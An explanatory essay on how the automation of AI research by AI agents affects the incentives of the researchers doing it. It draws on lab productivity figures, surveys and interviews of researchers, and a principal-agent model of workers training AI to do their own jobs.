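# The incentives of AI researchers as AI research is automated

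## What AI researchers do and how much of it AI now does

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the tasks involved in building new AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. Most of the evidence on it comes from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers at these labs now delegate much of their daily work to agents, which are AI models that can write and run programs, check the results and work for hours without step-by-step instructions.

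The people who build these agents are therefore automating part of their own job. Whether that is good or bad for them depends on their incentives. An incentive is anything that makes one action more rewarding than another for the person choosing, such as money, standing, interesting work or a safer world. A researcher who owns shares in a lab may gain if automation goes quickly, but may also lose if employers stop paying for a skill that took ten years to learn. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends heavily on which parts of the job AI can do.

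### The job, task by task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, picking the next idea). A finer division is more useful here. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model could learn as much from half the text if the lab first removed the repetitive parts. Choosing that question is one task. Another is designing an experiment that trains two small models, one on the full text and one on the trimmed text, with everything else equal, and deciding in advance which test scores would answer the question. Someone then has to write the code, run it on the lab's chips, and debug it when the job crashes. Someone also has to read the results and work out whether a one-point gap is real or noise.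 The last task is deciding what to do next, such as scaling the idea up, redoing the experiment or dropping it.

Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker when it lowers the demand for that worker's labour, and a complement when it raises it. The same machine can be a substitute for one worker and a complement to another. An AI that writes training code is a substitute for an engineer whose whole job is to write that code to somebody else's specification, since the lab needs fewer of those hours. It is a complement to the colleague who decides which experiments are worth running, because each experiment now takes less work to carry out, so the lab gets more from every hour spent choosing well.

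### Writing and running code

Automation has gone furthest in writing code. Before February 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic reported that the share was above 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that as of mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kahn's opening sentence describes this as more than three days of research output. That is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's, because an agent can put a full day's effort into an experiment that nobody needed.

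According to the same disclosure, the median researcher was spending over $600 a day on computing for agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000, so two people with the same job title may have automated very different amounts of their work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled most of the questions. But a person still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

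### What eight times the code is worth

Lines of code are a poor measure of research done. Anthropic acknowledges that its own figure, an eightfold rise, is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. The size of the overstatement can be roughly estimated.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, starts from the assumption that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. That is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. In the simplest standard model of production, known as Cobb-Douglas, research output is then

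output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5.

If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight. That factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 even when Kwa widely varies how easily code can substitute for the other tasks.

That still counts a line written by AI as equal to a line written by hand, which it probably isn't. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers produced between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a central figure that Kwa admits is shaky, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about 2.1-fold. Some code also works but barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project,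 which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point in October 2025, guessing that engineers' productivity might not even double with AI writing 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would have little value. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, but notes that others at METR disagree.

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that multiplies the speed-up of labour, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in computing power, raised to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, the 2.83-fold gain per researcher becomes a 1.77-fold gain in research progress. Adjusting for wordy code as well lowers this to about 1.5. Under this rule, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress;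 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five. The exponents are also guesses, but they show how a company can truthfully report eight times the code while its research moves less than twice as fast.

Surveying staff does not solve this problem. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much.

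### Choosing and judging

AI agents now outperform people at running experiments when someone else sets the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In a more open project, Anthropic had agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly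 to production-scale models.

Judgement is harder to test when there is no score. Anthropic tested it using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A model saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the human had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The rise is more informative than the level, because the human had made a mistake in every case. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

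In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then had the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's version as conference reviewers would. They used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have drifted away from what a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, a further budget for chips, and access to the open web.

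The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The team was surprised, because nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

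The reviewers rated the research poorly, however, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the human researchers' own. Then they tried each idea on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, gave it up when it failed, and settled for a weaker claim. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could do several tasks on the list, including writing, running, debugging and proposing a respectable first idea, but they could not tell when a result was worthwhile or when to start again.

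Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. They repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Within weeks, OpenAI began rolling out a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. So the finding applies to the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones.

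There is a deeper disagreement about how much these failures matter. Anthropic's essay argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents that cannot write a good NeurIPS paper might still do most of the work that advances frontier AI. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

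### How much of the whole, and how fast

Two newer measurements are meant to cover all of a lab's research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not directly measure how much faster the work gets done.

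Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research. Its August 2026 Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

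METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying the question at Anthropic with access to internal data. It concluded that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR measured the pace mainly with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the index included models from other developers.

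METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help competitors. The assessment's measure is also biased, because it relies on well-defined tasks, which agents do best.

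### Partial and full automation

Under partial automation, AI does some of the listed tasks and people must still do the rest. Under full automation, AI does all of them. A researcher's value to a lab drops sharply when automation goes from partial to full.

Suppose a project takes one researcher 40 hours, half of them coding, so the researcher finishes one project a week. If AI takes over the coding without needing any human time, the researcher finishes two projects a week, and the lab would lose both by letting that person go. If AI then takes over most of the remaining work, leaving two hours per project that only a person can do, AI is doing 95% of the job and the researcher finishes twenty projects a week. Once AI can do the last two hours too, output may rise again, but the lab no longer needs the researcher to produce it and has no reason to pay a person more for the work than it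 costs to run the AI.

Amdahl's law is the principle in computer science that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code, and reviewing became a scarcer skill than writing code.

Partial automation can raise the value of the remaining human tasks, but it doesn't have to. The example assumes that the lab wants twenty projects a week and has the chips to run them. If it has chips for only five, it needs just ten hours of human work a week, or a quarter of one researcher. The effect also depends on how many people can do the remaining task. If choosing good experiments is a rare talent, the people who have it gain. But if any competent engineer can do it once AI does the coding, engineers will compete for fewer hours of work.

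In the near future Anthropic considers most likely, AI does a substantial part of the development work while people set directions and judge results. OpenAI plans to go further and build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own questions. By its own metrics, it has already built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

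## What researchers say about automating their own work

Interviews and surveys suggest that some AI researchers think about what happens once AI can do the last few tasks in their jobs, but that most worry more about other things. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the questions in the main studies were about AI's dangers, benefits or timing, and researchers mostly had to bring up their own jobs themselves.

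### How often job loss comes up

The most detailed interviews come from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

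Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons were mostly about society. In 18 transcripts, participants said it makes the other risks worse, since AI that speeds up AI research brings every other dangerous ability closer. In 17, they feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. In only six did they mention people losing relevance or employment. Field and colleagues quote one person on that point, a professor in China who said "You become irrelevant" and expected companies to need fewer researchers.

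Others spoke of their own replacement in an oddly impersonal way. Asked what would show that AI research was being automated, several participants suggested the point at which "researchers are not needed anymore". A former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise require $1 million in researchers' salaries, but offered the figure to explain why labs would keep such models to themselves.

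Six out of 25 does not measure how many researchers fear for their jobs, because none of the interviewers' 14 core questions asked about participants' own job prospects. The questions covered what automation would look like, whether labs would release the resulting models, what the risks were and what governments should do. One asked what had brought participants to their research. A participant who was very worried about their job could easily have spent the hour on other subjects, such as treaties, without mentioning it.

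The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The team found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on topics like self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Field sorted the interview material into themes without a second reader to check, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions for the paper's charts, so the counts are best treated as rough.

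*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had recently published AI papers. The team emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote something, and 7.1% of them mentioned jobs. Jobs ranked fourth, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), and ahead of existential risk (3.4%). People working in firms mentioned jobs slightly more often than others, 9% against 7%.

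These answers concern employment in general. One respondent feared "massive unemployment" because AI might replace white-collar jobs entirely, but it is unclear whether the respondent was including their own job. O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about job loss among AI researchers, whereas a survey of early-career mathematicians in autumn 2026 did ask about their own chances of staying in the field. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked for only one worry, so the answers don't show what else worried respondents. The answers are old for this subject, because in mid-2024 Claude was still writing only a tiny part of Anthropic's code.

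### Inside one lab

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, partly about how they pictured their future roles (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Many found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic about the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant".

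Some hoped to specialise further, because they expected reviewing AI's work to demand more expertise, or to spend more time getting people to agree while AI handled the implementation. A team lead thought that nobody knew what would happen and that the best preparation was to be adaptable. Others were optimistic about the profession's future, including one who feared for junior developers but noted that they were also the most eager to learn new tools.

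Anthropic does not report how many people held each view. Its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, would not have supplied those numbers, because it has no question about careers or job loss. The closest question is about the share of their work that staff expect to be able to hand over fully to Claude in 12 months.

The survey's first question asks for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that people answering their employer under their own names may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them. They may also have held back about their fears, although the remarks above suggest that some felt free to speak. People with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, were also probably more likely to take part. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts on internal message channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply.

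Staff had already experienced losses unrelated to pay. One, who had been programming for 25 years, said that being good at it was a core part of their job satisfaction. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues brought them fewer questions, but admitted that those colleagues now got better answers and learned faster. Several people worried about their skills fading. One was concerned mainly about safety rather than employability, because checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people stop practising when Claude writes it.

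*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published ten months later, quotes similar but stronger remarks from its employees. One had written no code for about five months. Another felt, on days when everything worked, that "nothing I do matters", and on days when everything broke, had no idea what they had been doing. A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Anthropic chose which remarks to print, so they show that some of its staff feel this way but not how many.

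These losses affect a researcher's incentives even if the job is safe. If someone took a lower-paid research job because they loved the work, they lose some of what made up for the lower pay when an agent takes over the enjoyable part. So far, though, staff seem to have handed over a lot of work they disliked. On average, respondents in 2025 estimated that 44% of what they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Keeping the exciting tasks may get harder as colleagues who delegate everything get more done.

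### Labs and universities

Most of the lab researchers told Field and colleagues that steady improvement of existing methods could let AI take over their work, while academics more often saw an obstacle that would need a new idea. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because even experts can rarely recognise one in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. The two groups had only seven and nine people, so a couple of different participants could have changed these results.

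Participants explained the split in several ways. Some thought it came from experience. A former lab researcher, for example, had seen arguments that progress would stall turn out to be false. Lab staff also said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their leaders encouraged this.

Academics described something closer to a taboo on discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI in a loop that no longer needs people. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor explained that in universities, people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. A lab employee thought academics could not discuss the subject or they would "lose funding or something". That is an outsider's impression, and Field and colleagues give no case of a funder withdrawing a grant for this reason.

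Selection may explain much of the rest. Lab participants observed that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. If so, labs would have many believers even if working there changed nobody's mind. Sceptical participants added that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

So researchers in either place are under some pressure to hold the local view, or at least to keep quiet about their doubts. A PhD student who privately expects automation in five years may still write a grant proposal as if it were fifty years away. Neither group is neutral, though the lab staff see models and internal results that outsiders don't. Since the interviews, agents have taken over most of the engineering, as the lab researchers expected, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed at the kind of judgement the sceptics had pointed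 to.

In the University College London survey, people working at companies were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). This is some evidence against the idea that people in industry are especially likely to believe strong claims about AI, but the survey included any kind of company, and most companies are very different from a frontier lab.

### When they expected it to happen

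The largest attempt to estimate when AI research will be automated is a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. They surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, offering each $50 or an equivalent reward. Of those they reached, 2,778 people (15%) responded. Some respondents estimated when the job of "AI researcher" would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

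The combined forecast gave AI researchers' work a 50% chance of being automated by a date between 2047 and 2116. That date was later than the one for surgeons but, according to AI Impacts, about 25 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A mid-career researcher who believed the forecast had little reason to plan around it.

The range between those two years is wide because the survey's answers are inconsistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but when asked a related question about every *occupation*, they gave 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap. Wording also affected answers to the question about all tasks. People who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years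 implied 34 years. The exact year for "AI researcher" therefore deserves little weight, but the survey does show that most respondents thought automating that job was a long way off.

Respondents may also have thought their own work unusually hard to automate. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. This could reflect either bias or expertise, since people know the difficulties of their own trade better than those of other trades. In one version of the survey, 90% of those who saw the question about AI researchers answered it, so there is little sign of reluctance, although it was the question people skipped most often.

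The forecasts for single tasks are easier to test. In the preprint of the same survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported even odds that AI could replicate a good machine-learning paper within 12 years, or by about 2035, and research and write one within 19 years, or by about 2042. Replication now looks much nearer. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. CORE-Bench is easier than the survey's task, in which the model might not be given the code.

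The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished their papers, but reviewers rejected them. On that evidence, AI had not reached the survey's milestone of writing a good paper by the summer of 2026, though it was much closer than a forecast of 2042 suggests.

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits about the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Going by how these two said they spent their time, such agents could have done half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest effects, and the remaining four fell in between. One of the eight put the most optimistic limit at a productivity gain of 20% to 50%. None gave a date by which all of the work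 would be automated.

Only two of the five years have passed, and so far the two optimists' predictions have been closest for the frontier labs. By August 2025, staff in Anthropic's survey reported an average gain of 50%, and Kwa's rough estimate of the later gain is about 150%. The first figure is a self-report and the second depends on several guesses, so neither is conclusive. But these labs now routinely use agents that write code and run experiments on instruction. All eight interviewees were right about which work would be automated first. They expected engineering to drive the automation, and some named open-ended planning as something AI could not yet do.

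A lab researcher who expected fast progress in 2025 may still have underestimated it. The researcher, interviewed by Field and colleagues, planned around METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. They assumed that this length doubled every four months and might take five more doublings to reach 40 hours. That implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter, rising to about five hours after two doublings, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic, METR had by then found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours on this measure.

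The older surveys found little concern among people who expected much slower progress than they got. This evidence doesn't establish when AI will do the whole job.

### Why worried people keep working on it

In Field and colleagues' sample, 20 people called automated AI research a severe and urgent risk. Most of the seven lab employees in the sample were probably among them, since the paper describes the participants who weren't concerned as largely academics. These employees worked for companies that are trying to automate AI research. Anthropic's employees also kept using Claude while describing how it might make them irrelevant.

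Researchers' beliefs may explain part of this gap between fear and conduct. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Somebody can hold both views and decide that the work is worth the risk. Respondents also disagreed about whether AI should slow down: 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, 39% said faster progress and 27% said the current pace. A small majority thought that the danger of AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

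The best-supported explanation, at least for academics, is that they doubt automation will come soon. This fits the distant dates in the 2023 survey and the scepticism of the professors and students in 2025. It doesn't fit lab researchers who see a clear path to automation as well, but they may still expect several well-paid and interesting years before they become redundant. The Anthropic employee who was optimistic about the short term and pessimistic about the long term seems to have thought this way.

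Another common explanation is that somebody else would do the work anyway. If a lab can replace a researcher within weeks, quitting costs that researcher a salary and barely delays anything. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides indirect evidence of this thinking. In it, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI as broadly capable as people, is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that it is inevitable may remove a reason to hold back, but enthusiasts could also be persuading themselves that what they want is bound to happen. The question also measured what respondents wanted, not what they would do if a lab offered them a job.

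Comments from Anthropic's staff give some direct evidence that interest in the work motivates researchers to automate it. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point and instead felt excited to be able to do so much more. People like that currently enjoy the job because they are automating it. Others found a day of prompting Claude "not very fun or fulfilling", so the same desire for interesting work could eventually lead some of them to leave.

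None of these studies compares researchers' pay with their willingness to help automate their own jobs, though pay is the first explanation an economist would try. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% among both industry researchers and academics. If company salaries led people to play down the danger, we would expect a lower estimate from industry. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Neither result is much evidence about frontier labs, where pay is highest. Pay could also keep people in a job without changing their beliefs.

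Some researchers stay at a lab because they hope to influence how it uses the technology. The interviews offer a little support for that hope. A lab employee told Field and colleagues that the company's leaders raised these worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. That would give worried staff a reason to feel heard, but it is not evidence that the conversations changed any decision.

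The studies also tend to miss people who acted on their fears. Anthropic surveyed its current employees, so it missed anyone who had quit or turned down a job there because of such fears. Some lab researchers have resigned publicly, and others may have left without saying why. Four of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed had left frontier labs, but the paper does not report their reasons.

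## When it pays a researcher to help automate research

A researcher who stays at a lab still has to decide how much to help automate the work there. A researcher who is good at choosing experiments could write the method down for agents to copy, or keep it private. On spotting a flaw in an agent's plan, the researcher could explain it at length or quietly fix it by hand. Wu and Sundararajan (2025) model this kind of choice in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, where a worker can train an AI to do the worker's own job. Training makes the job easier, but it also changes how much the employer has to pay and whether the employer needs the worker at all. The model is about knowledge workers in general and is not tested on data from AI researchers.

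### Why effort earns more than it costs

The model needs four numbers:

- p0 is the chance that a project succeeds with the AI alone.
- p1 is the chance that it succeeds when a person also works hard on it.
- c is what working hard costs that person, in time and strain, measured in the same units as money.
- S is how much more a success is worth to the employer than a failure.

The employer sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. A failed training run might mean that the researcher was careless, or that the idea was never going to work. So the employer pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure. The bonus must be large enough that working hard beats coasting, which here means leaving the project to the AI and hoping. Working hard raises the chance of a bonus by p1 − p0 and costs c, so the smallest bonus that works is

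bonus = c / (p1 − p0).

A hard-working researcher collects this bonus with probability p1 and bears the cost c. What remains on average is

rent = p0 × c / (p1 − p0).

Economists call this an information rent, meaning pay above the cost of effort that an employer must offer because it cannot observe effort directly. The rent equals p0 times the bonus, which is what the researcher could expect to earn by coasting. If hard work left the researcher with less than that after the cost of effort, the researcher would coast.

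The employer can also drop the researcher and run the AI alone. That saves the researcher's average pay but lowers the chance of success, so the employer keeps paying for human effort only if

(p1 − p0) × S ≥ p1 × c / (p1 − p0).

The left side is what human effort adds and the right side is what it costs.

### Two ways to train the AI

Suppose a researcher starts with p0 = 0.2, p1 = 0.8 and c = 10, and can train the AI in one of two ways.

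| | Before training | Training mainly improves the AI alone | Training mainly improves the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| c | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Bonus for success | 16.67 | 15 | 7.14 |
| Average pay | 13.33 | 13.5 | 6.79 |
| Rent | 3.33 | 7.5 | 1.79 |
| Employer keeps the researcher if S is at least | 22.2 | 33.75 | 9.7 |

The researcher might give the AI hundreds of solved debugging problems, so that it can finish whole jobs unaided. Average pay then hardly changes, but the job takes much less effort, so the rent more than doubles to 7.5. But human effort now adds only 0.4 to the chance of success, down from 0.6. If S is 30 and a failure is worth nothing, the employer makes 13.5 on average with the researcher and 15 without, so the researcher loses the job and the higher rent.

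Alternatively, the researcher might teach the AI to prepare charts and check logs, while a person still has to interpret them. The researcher and the AI together now succeed 95% of the time, and the researcher's job is much safer. But a bonus less than half as large is now enough to motivate the researcher's effort, so the rent falls to 1.79.

So a worker who looks ahead may prefer to train an AI that can manage without them. Wu and Sundararajan find that such a worker will train the AI only if its solo performance improves faster than the pair's. When an AI often succeeds alone, success is poor evidence of the worker's effort, so the employer has to leave the worker more money to motivate it. This rent equals c divided by (p1/p0 − 1), where p1/p0 is the pair's chance of success relative to the AI's alone. The worker therefore gains from training the AI when the divisor shrinks by a larger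 percentage than c. Improving the AI's solo performance shrinks the divisor by 73%, from 3 to 0.8, while c falls by 40%, so the rent rises. Improving the pair's performance shrinks the divisor by only 7% while c halves, so the rent falls.

The employer's preferences are the opposite. If S is 40, its average profit is 18.7 before training, 22.5 if only the AI improves and 31.2 if the pair improves. In this example, the employer would much rather have a productive researcher at half the pay than an AI that can nearly replace one. Researchers who worry only about being replaced may overlook the risk of keeping their jobs at lower pay.

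A strategic worker would also stop training before the employer could do without them. Suppose S is 30 and training moves all three numbers steadily from the first column of the table to the second. The researcher would stop about 73% of the way, with a rent of about 6.5. Wu and Sundararajan call this point the displacement threshold. It comes sooner when success matters less to the employer, so they expect AI to replace people first in low-stakes work, such as making pictures for a blog post. A lab might let an agent make the charts for an internal memo long before it lets one run a large training job unsupervised.

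### Tasks that are easy to check or easy to fix

A researcher's column depends on the task's verifiability and editability. Verifiability is how well a manager can judge the AI's output without the worker's help. When it is high, the manager can use the output directly, so training mostly raises p0. Editability is how easily the worker can correct the output. Training on a highly editable task quickly lowers c, which reduces the bonus. Workers therefore have the most reason to train an AI on tasks whose output is easy to check but hard to correct.

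Wu and Sundararajan put software maintenance in that group, but class new software features and mathematical proofs as hard to check and hard to fix. In AI research, it is easy to check whether a training program runs faster, but hard to check whether a research question was well chosen. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, needed the people who wrote the original papers to grade their agents' attempts. On this model, a far-sighted researcher would help automate the engineering but hold back from helping to automate the judgement.

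That is roughly the order in which automation has happened, but it is weak support for the model. Developers also find it easier to train an AI on tasks with a clear score, whatever their staff want. Verifiability can change, too. A researcher who builds a reliable automatic grader for research proposals makes judgement easier to check, and may do more to replace human judgement than a colleague who spends months demonstrating it. For now, the gap between p1 and p0 is probably still wide for research as a whole. Early evidence from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can automate AI research and development, points to "No", according to Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

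One of Wu and Sundararajan's examples fits their model badly. They suggest that an investment-banking analyst will be more willing to improve an AI system if the bank still needs the analyst to vouch for the system's results. But a bank that needs someone to vouch for the results can't check them itself, and in the model, training lowers the rent in that case. The example makes more sense for an analyst who cares mainly about keeping the job.

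### The short-sighted worker

So far, the model has assumed that the worker foresees how the employer will respond. Wu and Sundararajan also consider a short-sighted worker, who trains the AI after the employer has fixed this year's bonus and ignores what happens next year. This worker always trains the AI as much as possible because, with the bonus fixed, every improvement either raises the chance of collecting it or reduces the worker's effort.

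Suppose the bonus stays at 16.67 for the year. Training that improves the pair raises the researcher's gain from 3.33 to 10.83, but the rent drops to 1.79 when the employer resets the bonus the next year. Training that improves the AI alone raises the gain to 9 for the year, but if S is 30 the researcher then loses the job. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that the training with the highest immediate benefit also carries the greatest risk of replacement. That doesn't hold in general, because in this example improving the pair gives the researcher both the larger immediate gain and the safer job.

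Taking the windfall isn't always a mistake either. The researcher who improved the pair gains 7.5 in the first year and loses about 1.54 in each later year, so they fall behind only after five later years. Someone who expects AI to take over the whole job within three years, whatever they do, would do better to take the money. The windfall also depends on the employer failing to plan ahead. An employer that expected the training would offer the lower bonus from the start, and one that planned to replace the worker would offer no bonus.

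The short-sighted worker has a safer job if the AI gets worse without fresh human examples. In the case where the employer made 13.5 with the researcher and 15 without, the researcher keeps the job if the AI's chance of succeeding alone would fall from 0.5 to below 0.45. Wu and Sundararajan describe a cycle in which the employer lays off a worker, waits for the AI to get worse, and hires the worker back to retrain it. AI research changes quickly, so this kind of decline is plausible. But a lab that still employs hundreds of other researchers has plenty of fresh examples and little reason to rehire anyone to retrain the AI.

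### When other labs are hiring

In the model, a worker who leaves gets nothing. This poorly describes a researcher whom rival labs are trying to hire. Suppose a rival's offer would leave the researcher 20 better off after the cost of effort. The current employer must match that, and because 20 is more than the rent in any column of the table, pay no longer depends on how hard effort is to observe. The employer now keeps the researcher if (p1 − p0) × S is at least 20 + c, so S must be at least 50 before training, 65 if training improves the AI alone and about 36 if it improves the pair.

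The surprising result no longer holds. The researcher earns 20 either way and should train the AI to be a good partner, since that makes the job safer. The advice therefore depends on whether pay comes mainly from competition between employers or from the difficulty of observing effort. For well-known researchers it is probably competition, at least while rival employers still need people. But if the rivals' AI also improves, their offers shrink and the original model increasingly applies again.

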